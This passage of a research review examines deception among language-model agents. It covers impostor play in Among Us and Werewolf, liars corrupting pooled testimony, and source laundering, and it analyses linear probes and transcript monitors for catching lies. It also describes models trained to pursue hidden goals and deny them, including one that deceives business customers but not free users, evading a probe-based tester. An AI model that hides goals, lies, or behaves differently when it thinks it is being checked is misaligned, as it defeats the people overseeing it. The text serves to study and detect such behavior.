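Cheap talk can also make behavior more predictable. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small language models play four two-player games for ten rounds. In half the runs, each player sent one sentence before acting. Players switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, both players also chose the cooperative action more often, and average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round. An earlier study of the prisoner's dilemma, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, found steadier play even though its prompts told agents to treat their partner's statements with caution.

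Trust does not explain all of this improvement. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 switched at every opportunity in 91.5% of its runs, even in a game where one action is always better, so much of the improvement came from breaking this odd habit. When Lorè and colleagues replayed fixed game histories, irrelevant text reduced Qwen's expected switching by 7 points, and the partner's real message reduced it by 13. For another model, Falcon 3, irrelevant text worked about as well as the real message. Messages also made play less steady in five of the 96 comparisons. All four models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems.

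### When talk helps both sides

Whether a promise helps depends on what the speaker wants to do once the listener believes it. In the stag hunt, one of the four games, each player gets 5 if both cooperate. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 3, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the listener believes a promise to cooperate and does so, the speaker gets 5 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it, so it has good reason to keep it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the speaker gets 3 by keeping its word and 5 by breaking it. The listener's belief therefore makes betrayal tempting, and the promise is credible only if future dealings are worth enough to outweigh that temptation.

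Pure opponents have little to promise each other. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models fought one-on-one battles in which each side tried to destroy the other's base. The models sent many diplomatic messages but almost never reached an agreement. In Diplomacy and the sustainability game, agents have some shared interests and some opposed ones, so they can use the same channel to propose useful plans and to trick each other.

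Exploitation is most likely when the listener treats a promise as binding and the speaker does not. *When Agents Lie* found this in groups that mixed models from different companies. Some models used announcements to coordinate while others treated them as non-binding, and the resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A model that does well among copies of itself may therefore be easy to exploit in a mixed group.

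### What reputation cannot do

Reputation deters betrayal only if later partners know about it. In the forklift example with nine more weeks expected, the betrayer loses 18 if every later partner knows. If only a share r of later dealings are with partners who know, the loss is 18r, which exceeds the gain of 2 only if r is more than 1/9. When partners are anonymous, r is zero beyond the current relationship. *SODE* studies this by letting agents remember what happened within a ten-round match but hiding who their partners were in earlier matches. *When Agents Lie* cites a benchmark in which cooperation sustained by repeated play declined when partners varied.

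Replacing an agent has much the same effect. A company can retire an agent with a bad record and start another under a new name. It can also put a different model behind a trusted name, so that the good record was earned by a system that no longer makes the decisions. Even the risk of losing a perfect record cannot deter an agent from a betrayal that gains it more than everything it stands to lose. In the example, a single opportunity worth more than 18 would be enough, and an agent could keep many small promises while waiting for it.

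Agents that meet only once need others to tell them how a partner has behaved. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) analyzes a game in which one agent can give up a small amount to give another a larger benefit, and no two agents meet twice. Public gossip about past behavior can make generosity worthwhile, because a later stranger may reward it. But gossip is also cheap talk, and an agent that breaks its promises can lie about who broke theirs. The sustainability game avoided this problem because the simulation compared each declaration with the attack that followed. Agents outside a simulation would need a record of promises and actions that none of them can falsify.

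## Hidden-role games and the lie detectors tested on them

In a hidden-role game, some players secretly work against the rest, and the others must decide whom to believe from what players say and the little they have seen. In Diplomacy, by contrast, everyone knows which power each player controls, and a broken promise shows up in the next set of moves. Hidden-role games suit research on lying because the rules give some players a reason to deceive and the software records everyone's true role.

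Among Us is one of the most studied hidden-role games. Most players are crewmates, who win by finishing a set of tasks or by voting out every impostor. The impostors know each other's roles and win by killing crewmates until the two sides are equal in number. In text versions of the game, each player is a language model that reads a description of its room and the players in it, then picks an action from a list. Players can move or do a task, and impostors can kill someone or pretend to do a task. When a player reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk and then vote, and whoever gets the most votes leaves the game.

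### What impostors said in 1,100 games

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 of these games, each with four to eight players, one to three of them impostors. Llama 3.2, an open model family from 2024, played every role. Each meeting had three rounds of talk before the vote. Another language model, Gemini, then sorted the players' statements in two ways.

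The first way follows speech act theory, which classifies statements by what the speaker is doing with them. A directive tries to get listeners to do something, such as check a certain room. A representative asserts a fact, such as having seen someone near the body. About 98% of all statements were directives. Representatives made up 1.7% of impostors' statements and 0.5% of crewmates', which suggests that impostors spent slightly more time explaining and denying. However, the labels are unreliable, since Gemini sorted the statements three times and gave the same label all three times in only 41% of cases.

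The second way sorts deceptive statements into falsification (saying something false), concealment (leaving out something relevant) and equivocation. For example, an impostor equivocates by saying it was near the storage room earlier but didn't really see what happened. Equivocation made up 91.2% of the statements, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%, and Gemini could not classify the rest.

Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages outright lies but not vagueness. That may be right, but they did not test a model without such training. The model may also just talk vaguely whatever its role, since equivocation was the most common label even for crewmates, who had nothing to hide.

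Games with more ejections had more vague statements (a correlation of 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But these games also have more meetings, so impostors speak more often and would make more vague statements even if their way of talking didn't change. The speech-act labels do not show impostors becoming more defensive either. Statements labelled as representatives made up 1.2% of what impostors said in the run-up to an ejection, compared with 1.7% overall.

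None of the three kinds of deception predicted who won.

### Why the amount of talk did not predict wins

Milkowski and Weninger also used a regression to see which features of a game were associated with a crew victory. Crews won more often in games with more ejections, more crewmates and fewer impostors. The number of discussions and the length of statements made almost no difference.

This analysis cannot show that talk has little effect on who wins. Talk helps a crew mainly by leading to votes, so comparing games with the same number of ejections removes most of the effect talk could have. Voting out every impostor is also one of the ways to win, so ejections predict victory partly by definition. And the regression measures only how much players said, but persuasion depends on what they said and who believed it.

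Better evidence comes from changing how players talk. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, divided each meeting into three stages in which players reported where they had been, questioned each other's accounts, and then argued for a vote. Crews were less successful at ejecting impostors without these stages. The size of the drop is unclear, because the thesis gives it as 22 percentage points in the text and 7 in a chart.

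How much talk can matter also depends on the rules. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us inside the video game Minecraft, where models see the world through images and move around in it. In one set of 192 games, crews won 105, only seven of them by voting out the impostors and the other 98 by finishing their tasks. Lies told in meetings therefore had little chance to decide the result.

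Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* describes a game with no map and no killing. Three of four players receive the same word and the fourth receives a related one. They all describe their words, then vote on who has the different word. Across 90,720 games with nine models, the impostor's win rate ranged from 28% to 69%. Since players can only talk and vote, what they say must account for much of that range.

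### Stronger models and outright lies

Earlier studies had suggested that better models make better impostors. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 escaped detection as the killer more often than smaller models in Hoodwinked, a similar text game. It also describes a GPT-4-based system for Werewolf, where villagers try to identify the wolves among them. When playing a wolf, the system won as often as people did. These wins may not require much insight into other players' minds. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) points out that players can do well in the usual game by tracking only how suspicious each player looks. It adds a jester, who benefits from looking suspicious, to make that shortcut fail.

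Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) compared 18 models over 2,054 games of *Among Us*, each with five crewmates and two impostors. They gave each model two chess-style Elo ratings, one for its results as an impostor and one for its results as a crewmate. An impostor rated 200 points above the average crewmate should win about 76% of the time. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher impostor ratings than other models, but were not clearly better as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models have improved more at deceiving than at detecting deception. But the impostor rating, which they call "Deception Elo", depends only on wins, so a model can raise it by killing efficiently without fooling anyone.

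Ahn and colleagues looked at what impostors did as well as whether they won. They tested 12 newer models in 1,152 games, with prompts that explained the rules but suggested no deceptive tactics. For the three most and three least successful impostors, another model labeled each deceptive act. This table shows how often each of the six won and what share of its deceptive acts fell into each of three groups. Most of the remaining acts involved stalking victims, killing and escaping.

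| Model | Games won as impostor | Acting like a crewmate | False statements | Vague or guarded speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 40% | 29% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67% | 25% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66% | 38% | 33% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 15% | 51% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 26% | 44% | 3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 37% | 29% | 35% | 3% |

When these models deceived by speaking, they told an outright lie at least nine times in ten, whereas Llama 3.2 seldom did. They invented alibis, accused other players and backed up each other's stories. Some of the contrast may come from the labels. Ahn and colleagues had eight categories for false statements and only two for equivocation, so they may not have counted much of the kind of vague talk that Gemini labeled in the Llama games. Still, the finding that impostors seldom lie outright does not extend to these newer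 models.

Ahn and colleagues conclude that impostors' actions contributed more to winning than their talk did. In the 192 games, impostor wins had a correlation of 0.43 with killing when no witness was near, 0.16 with accusing an accuser, and none with inventing an alibi. This is unsurprising, since impostors win by killing. The evidence on pretending to do tasks is mixed. The three best impostors did it 12.6 times per game and the three worst 1.9 times, but in the 192 games it was not positively linked to winning.

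Ahn and colleagues also say that Kimi K2.5 won mainly by lying. The table gives little support for this, because Qwen3.5-9B had almost the same mix of deceptive acts and won little more than half as often. Kimi may have won more because its lies were more convincing or because it played better in other ways, and we can't tell which by counting types of lie.

### Suspicion before and after a meeting

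To measure deception more directly, Mirakhor asked every player before and after each discussion for the probability that each of the others was an impostor. The tests covered 8,718 games and 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

When each of the 21 models played against copies of itself, crewmates' suspicion of the real impostor rose by 0.5 to 17 percentage points over the average meeting, depending on the model. Mirakhor concludes that impostors won by killing and surviving, without successfully deceiving anyone.

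That goes too far, because an honest impostor would confess and raise suspicion to 100%. An impostor whose lies hold the increase to 5 points has misled its listeners a great deal. Bayes' rule also predicts some increase. If crewmates correctly understood how impostors talk, their average suspicion of the real impostor could never fall during a meeting, because anything impostors say more often than crewmates do should raise suspicion. Mirakhor's measure would show a decrease only if listeners misjudged the speaker. Measuring the lies' effect would require comparing them with silence or with a different story.

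The simulator also helped both sides. It checked players' claims about where they had been and marked some as lies for the listeners. Impostors received a ready-made alibi and a choice of three lies, and had to rewrite statements that gave them away. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the models would invent or detect lies unaided.

The scores in the thesis suggest that detection is not "solved", although the thesis says it is. Detection skill is 1 minus the average squared error of a player's suspicions. Suppose one player has died and a crewmate suspects all the other survivors equally. With one impostor among three others, the crewmate is wrong by 2/3 about the impostor and by 1/3 about each of the two innocent players, which gives a score of about 0.78. With two impostors among four others, the score is 0.75. Crews in the five-player game, which has one impostor, averaged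 0.87, so they clearly learned something. Crews in the six-player game with two impostors averaged 0.75, about the same as if they had spread suspicion evenly.

Impostors won 54% of those six-player games and 7% of the five-player ones. Mirakhor attributes much of the difference to impostors covering for each other. The rules could also explain it, since two impostors facing four crewmates need only two kills to win.

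In games between different models, impostors' win rates correlated at 0.22 with how well they kept suspicion low, which could be due to chance. Win rates correlated at 0.47 with a combined score for kills and survival. Ranking models by wins, as the earlier Elo ratings do, is therefore a poor way to find the best deceivers.

### Two kinds of lie detector

Crewmates can rely only on what others say and what they happen to see. A company that runs the model can also examine its internal activity, which makes two kinds of lie detector possible.

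A transcript monitor is a language model that reads another model's messages and actions and rates how suspicious they look. It can check any model whose messages it can read, including another company's. A more active version questions the other model several times and compares the answers. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, groups this method with other tests of outward behavior. But if an honest model and a lying one produce the same text, a monitor that sees only the text must give both the same score.

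A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity. For each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and c is a constant. The probe takes little compute because the model has already computed h. But a buyer's agent cannot use a probe on a seller's agent that runs on someone else's computers, so probes mainly help whoever operates the agent that is speaking.

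### How researchers train and score a probe

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained their probes on Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. They began with pairs of labeled examples. One set combined factual questions and answers with an instruction to pretend to be either honest or dishonest. They ran each example through the model and recorded the 5,120 activations at layer 20 of 40 for each of the last ten tokens. They then adjusted the probe's weights until its scores matched the labels as closely as possible on 80% of the examples, and tested it on the other 20%. Finally, they tested it on Among Us games that were not in its training data.

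The usual measure of a lie detector is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A probe trained on contrasting examples from earlier research scored 0.94 for lying in the game and 0.99 for deception.

The 0.99 is weaker evidence of lie detection than it seems, because GPT-4o-mini's labels for which outputs were deceptive nearly coincided with whether the player was an impostor. The prompt tells each player its role, so a probe could score very well by recognizing that the model is playing an impostor, whether or not the current statement misleads anyone. The probes also failed on a set of true and false answers that came with no instruction to be dishonest, which would make sense if they had learned to recognize a dishonest role rather than false statements.

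Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many features with rough descriptions. The feature described as promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.97. But when the researchers strengthened or weakened such features in Llama 3.3, impostors either played as before or produced nonsense. A feature can therefore correlate with deception without controlling it.

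### False alarms when lies are rare

Suppose 1% of statements are lies, and a detector catches 95% of lies but wrongly flags 5% of honest statements. Out of 10,000 statements, 100 are lies, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest statements, so only 95 of its 590 alarms are right, or about one in six.

The same detector's alarms would be right far more often in a game. If impostors made two of every seven statements and always lied, 88% of the alarms would be right. Hidden-role games contain much more deception than most workplaces, so an alarm's reliability in a game is a poor guide to its reliability elsewhere. For half of the alarms to be right when 1% of statements are lies, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of honest statements to just under 1%.

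AUROC does not show this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that raise too many false alarms to be usable. Two detectors can have nearly the same AUROC and still catch very different numbers of lies when false alarms must be rare.

### Larger probes against transcript monitors

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 labeled conversations of 28 kinds, including Among Us games played with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's software. They tested linear probes and more complex ones that combine activity from many layers and tokens. Most training examples were statements that contradicted something earlier in the same conversation, so the researchers could label them without knowing what the model believed.

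The researchers then applied the probes to AI agents doing computer tasks, some of them instructed to do a second task the user had not asked for. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer, once as "yes" and once as "no". They used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers to measure how much "no" looked like a lie.

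On two collections of such tasks, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best transcript monitors. The gap was much larger when the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of innocent steps. At that limit, on the largest Qwen model, the best probe's detection rate for steps taken after the second task had begun was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor using the Kimi K3 model. But the monitors could not read the agent's private reasoning, and one that could might do better.

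Even a 1% false-alarm rate per step can be too high for a long-running agent. If false alarms were independent, an honest agent taking 100 steps would set off at least one in 63% of its runs. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower that figure, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also expect them to be a problem in practice. In the longer tasks, a general question about unrequested actions produced too many false alarms, so they asked specifically about a hidden side task. An operator who does not know what to look for may struggle to choose such a specific question.

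### Lies that probes catch and miss

In a harder test, the text gives no clue whether the model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. One invented citations when asked about AI safety. The researchers asked each model about its real goal and about goals it did not have, so a similar denial could be a lie or the truth.

Seven of the eight models came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which had found probes ineffective on them, according to Hollinsworth and colleagues. The new probes scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on a model trained to hide its ability in mathematics. The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which they asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared how likely it was to reply yes or no. This did about as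 well, with a median score of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the low score on the mathematics model does not necessarily reflect a flaw in the probe, because the model may not have believed that it had the goal. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior, the probe's score rose to 0.93. Cooney, Africa and Irving had raised the same concern about many earlier tests, in which the models may not have held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Either way, someone who relies on the model's answer is misled, because the model denies a goal it was trained to pursue and the detector does not flag the denial.

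The eighth model shows how this could mislead a safety tester. The researchers trained it to steer business customers towards renting computers from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with users of the free version. When it denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies, with false alarms on 2% of honest answers. When it made the same denials to free users, the probe flagged 2% of them, no more than its false alarm rate. A tester who questioned only the free version would hear a denial and see no alarm, even though the same model was misleading business customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, when acting as the free version, in some sense believes it has no such goal.

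Probes did very well on political falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 sensitive questions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood. The probes separated false answers from true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But the test excluded ambiguous answers, keeping only those rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100.

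These probes are designed to detect only statements that the model believes are false, not equivocation or misleading truths. Even a perfect detector of this kind would not have flagged the support agent that misled its customer by calling a laptop's panel "responsive".

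## One liar among agents who each know part of the facts

Agents that belong to different companies usually cannot inspect each other's internal activity, so they have to judge each claim by comparing it with other claims. This is hardest when each agent knows something the others don't. Suppose a pallet goes missing from a warehouse and five agents each hold the records of one shift. They can find out what happened only by combining their records, so each has to rely on the others for the shifts it did not see. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage a single liar does to such a group.

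### A turnip that moves three times

In one of the study's 120 stories, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the pantry. Five copies of one language model each play a character. Each copy receives only the information its character saw and must work out where the turnip ended up.

| Agent | What it saw |
|---|---|
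| Amelia | Pantry to box |
| Ella | The turnip in the pantry at the start, then pantry to box |
| Mason | The turnip in the pantry at the start, and later box to bottle |
| Hannah | Box to bottle, then bottle to pantry |
| Lucas | Bottle to pantry |

Each agent knows the order of the events it saw, but not where they fall in the whole story. Lucas put the turnip in the pantry, but someone could have moved it after he left. Mason, Lucas and either Amelia or Ella can find the answer together, because each move must start where the previous one ended. The turnip starts in the pantry, so the only order that uses all three moves is pantry, box, bottle, pantry. The instructions forbid assuming a move nobody reported, so the turnip must be in the pantry.

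### Honest and deceptive runs

GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 each played every story twice. In one run all five agents were honest. In the other, an agent that had seen the last move tried to convince the rest that the object was where it had been just before that move. In the turnip story, Hannah lies and the false location is the bottle. The events, the other agents' knowledge and their initial testimony were the same in both runs.

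The liar used one of three methods, each in 40 stories. It could invent an extra move, as when Hannah says that the turnip went back to the bottle after Lucas moved it. It could claim to have been watching later than it was, so that an old sighting seemed to be the latest. Or it could claim that a true message about the old location had arrived after the last move.

The agents privately recorded their beliefs after learning what their own character saw, after reading everyone's testimony, and after each of three rounds of public discussion. They could name a location or answer "unknown". The testimony stayed on a shared board that labeled each claim with its source and whether that source had seen the event or only heard about it.

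The table shows the results after the last round, across 360 runs of each kind. A majority means at least three of the four agents other than Hannah or her counterpart.

| Result | All honest | One liar |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the false location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No agreement, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.5% | 42.2% |

Part of this drop follows from the design. Two agents saw the last move, and the one that stayed honest still reported it. But in the turnip story, Lucas's testimony doesn't contradict Hannah's, because he cannot rule out a move after his own. A listener who thinks lying is rare would have good reason to believe her. Yan and colleagues checked that in every deceptive run the public evidence fitted two locations, depending on which of the two witnesses the agents distrusted. The agents' instructions were to answer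 "unknown" in such cases, so many of the runs without agreement were arguably reasonable. The rise in wrong majorities, from 4.4% to 43.3%, is better evidence of harm.

Grok-4.5 had the most correct majorities in honest runs and the fewest with a liar, a fall of 79 percentage points. This fall does not make it the most gullible of the three models, because it started with the most correct majorities and answered "unknown" more often than DeepSeek-v4-pro, which tended to accept the false location. With a liar present, the share of votes for the false location rose by 38 points for Grok-4.5 and by 44 for each of the other two, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

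### When the damage happened

Before the agents read any testimony, more than 75% of their answers were "unknown". Most of the damage came as soon as they read it. Correct majorities were already 49 percentage points less common in the deceptive runs, and the final gap was 58 points.

Discussion helped the honest groups, and the share with a correct majority rose from about 62% to 72.5%. In the deceptive runs, the share with a correct majority barely changed, but the share with a wrong majority rose from 27.5% to 43.3% as undecided groups settled on the false location.

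To see how the lie spread, Yan and colleagues traced public claims back through earlier messages to the original testimony. The three agents that had not seen the last move mentioned both witnesses about equally often, but up to 71% of their statements supported the liar's account and only about 25% supported the honest witness's. By the third round, statements based only on the lie were also further from the original testimony, at an average of 2.7 steps, compared with 1.3 for statements based only on the honest witness's account. Agents whose statements drew on both accounts voted for the truth less than 45% of the time.

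Besides repetition, the liar benefited from what honest agents said. Mason last saw the turnip in the bottle and truthfully said so, which made Hannah's claim look better supported than it was. Every story had one or two honest agents in this position.

### After the liar left

In a follow-up with GPT-5.5, the agent that would have lied left before the discussion. When it left without saying anything useful, the other four still reached a correct majority in 93 of the 120 stories, so they did not need its evidence. When it gave false testimony before leaving, they reached a correct majority in only 37. This was close to the result when the liar stayed and argued, so most of the harm came from one false statement.

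In the last round of these discussions, 273 honest agents still cited the absent liar's testimony, and 197 of them accepted it. Yan and colleagues conclude that honest agents keep a lie going without the liar's help. The honest agents did repeat the lie, but the false testimony also stayed on the board, where every agent saw it again each round. The test therefore cannot show whether repetition by honest agents alone would have kept the lie going.

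Another follow-up added three observers who had seen none of the events. When they only read the finished discussion, they reached a correct majority in 32 runs and a wrong one in 18, compared with 31 correct and 51 wrong for the four honest participants. The observers needed only two votes out of three for a majority, so they were more cautious than these counts suggest. When they joined the discussion, wrong majorities among all seven honest agents fell by 90%, but correct majorities fell too. The observers had only the public evidence, which fitted two locations, so they could prevent errors but had no sound way to tell which location was correct.

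### Counting one source three times

Repetition may explain some of the growth in wrong majorities after the first reading, if agents counted each repetition of a claim as a separate witness. It cannot explain the damage at the first reading, because the discussion had not started.

Suppose a buyer's agent thinks a forklift's battery is equally likely to be sound or failing. An inspector who is right 70% of the time says it is sound, which makes the odds 7 to 3. Two other agents then repeat the inspector's finding. They add no evidence, so the buyer should stay at 70%. A buyer that mistakes them for independent inspectors multiplies the odds three times:

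(7/3)³ = 12.7 to 1, or 93%

Over 100 such cases, this buyer expects to be wrong 7 times but is wrong 30 times. Now suppose a second inspector, just as reliable, says the battery is failing. The two findings cancel out, and the buyer should return to 50%. If it counts the first inspector's finding three times and the second's once, the repetition moves it from 50% to 84%, or odds of 5.4 to 1, in favor of the first.

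A listener cannot always tell from reports alone whether their agreement is independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) considers two matching reports that are each right 70% of the time. The listener should be 70% sure if the second report is a copy of the first, and 84.5% sure if it is independent. Since the listener sees the same two reports either way, any single probability it chooses will be off by at least 7 points in one of the cases.

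Reports from a common source can still add something, for example when two agents read the same long document and make different mistakes. In Bara's statistical model, if the errors in k reports have a correlation of ρ, the reports are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three exact copies (ρ = 1) are worth one report. With ρ = 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5, and no number of them is worth more than two.

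Language models sometimes treat copies of a claim as confirmation of it. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested four older models on news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
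|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

More copies were not always more persuasive, since ten persuaded Llama 3.2 and phi4 less often than three did. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently used the note about the source, but the note did not help it tell true claims from false ones. All four models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected true reports that came from a single source.

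### Tracing claims to their origin

An obvious remedy is to record where each claim came from and count each source once. Software that looks for similar wording cannot reliably trace claims to their sources afterward. The detector that Metales and colleagues built linked 92% of lightly edited copies to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. The agents therefore need to record the source of information when they pass it on.

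Agents also need to use information about where a claim came from. In *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), twelve models answered questions from five web pages that all led back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. GPT-4o-mini presented the claim as established in 96% of cases, while GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models did so in 5% or fewer. When the pages were equally neutral in tone and only the citations differed, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus clearly distinguished one origin from two. GPT-4o-mini was still wrong in 22 of 30 cases when shown a map of the citations, but made no errors when told what conclusion to draw from the map.

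The conclusion that a claim is weakly sourced can easily get lost between agents. GPT-4o identified 97 of the 100 weakly sourced claims when asked directly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict on the sources to the summary reduced this to three. A group could therefore have one capable agent trace the sources and pass on its verdict with every summary, though the whole group would then depend on that agent.

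Training can also help when there is a reliable record of where each report came from. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models to keep their answer when a report only repeated known evidence and to change it when the report added something new. After eight repetitions, their beliefs had drifted about 90% less than those of models trained only to give the right probability. The prompts stated which report came from which, so the models did not have to detect copying themselves.

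A simple instruction to count each source once is less dependable. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested it with two sources that made three reports each, varying how far the reports from one source shared its errors. When those errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly and became less accurate, because it made them discard useful evidence. The instruction improved GPT-6 Luna's answers. It made Claude Haiku 5.5 worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

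A more basic limit is that even perfect tracing would not reveal which witness to distrust in the turnip story. The board already named the source of every claim, and an agent that traced them all would find one witness for the extra move and another for the move to the pantry. That should keep the agent from treating repetition as support. As with the observers, tracing would probably lead to fewer wrong majorities and more answers of "unknown".

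A liar can also falsify the record of where information came from. Bara points out that agents that want to look independent have a reason to hide what they copied. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a source changes how much weight models give a message, even when nothing confirms that the message came from that source.

### Keeping a record of every change of belief

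*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes recording what each agent believes as well as where claims came from. Each belief would have an entry with its strength, uncertainty, supporting evidence, the reliability of its source and a score for how open it is to manipulation. Before a message changed an entry, the system would check whether the evidence justified the change. It would limit or reject a large change that had little evidence behind it and seemed to exploit a weakness, for example when flattery makes a risky investment look bold.

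A second check reduces the influence of a majority when its members share sources, offer little evidence, seem to be coordinating or all come from one cluster of agents. In the turnip story, this should stop three agents that repeat Hannah from counting as three witnesses. The system would also let an investigator find every belief that rested on her testimony and withdraw it if she turned out to be lying. The group would still have to discover the lie, and a source-reliability score gives no warning about an agent that has never lied before.

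The evidence for the proposal is preliminary. Li and colleagues' simulations assume how beliefs respond to manipulation, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it. On a test of deception involving images, a prototype cut unsafe answers from 68% to 8%, while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless cases. In 400 attacks on agents' tools and memory, it cut the rate at which the agent chose the attacker's tool from 6.5% to zero. Neither test involved a group pooling testimony.

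Li and colleagues acknowledge that translating ordinary language into belief entries can introduce errors, and that the extra machinery may not be worthwhile for short, low-risk tasks. The records could also help someone manipulate a user by showing which of the user's beliefs are easiest to change.

### False conclusions from true fragments

Even a perfect record of sources does not help when every statement in it is true. In *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents read social media posts that someone had selected to suggest a rumor without stating it as fact. For example, posts about the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo placed a police officer at the scene when the attack began and later reported the officer's death. Agents concluded that the officer was the first victim, though no post said so. This is paltering spread over several messages, and the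 listener makes the false inference. In tests of 14 models, agents accepted the suggested rumor 74.4% of the time with commercial models and 70.6% with openly available ones. These rates include any rumor that the posts did not establish, whether or not it was shown to be false.

Asking more agents helped little. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a November follow-up in which five copies of one model read the same posts and voted. Majorities still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumors, depending on the group of models. Another model, which reviewed the posts and all five reports, accepted 58% to 70%. Because the five agents shared a model and a set of posts, their agreement was much weaker evidence than five separate investigations would have been.

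The follow-up also tested a monitor that warns the agent when posts promote a conclusion but none of them directly establishes it. The warning raised the accuracy of four models' decisions by 6 to 29 percentage points. But only 39% of the sets of posts about non-rumor claims contained a post with direct support, so a strict version of the rule would flag most of those sets too. It would also flag the true answer in the turnip story, because no single agent's testimony establishes that the turnip ended up in the pantry.

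## Reaching agreement when some agents lie

The agents in the turnip experiment all read the same board, so the liar had to tell everyone the same story. But when agents exchange private messages, a liar can tell them different things. Suppose several agents drive a warehouse's forklifts and must either all stop for an inspection or all keep working. A dishonest supervisor could tell one driver to stop and another to continue, and each would think it was following the group's plan. Computer scientists first met this problem in hardware, where a broken sensor can send different readings to different computers.

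Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described it as a story about generals camped around an enemy city. Lamport later wrote that a story was the best way to attract attention to a problem. A commander sends each lieutenant an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. A traitor may send any message at all, and researchers now call a group member like this a Byzantine agent. A solution must meet two conditions whatever the traitors do:

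- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

### Three generals and one traitor

If messages are unsigned, a lieutenant still knows who sent each message it receives, but cannot check what one general says about another's messages. One traitor among three generals then makes the problem unsolvable.

Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1, "The commander said retreat." Lieutenant 1 must attack despite the conflicting messages, because the commander is loyal.

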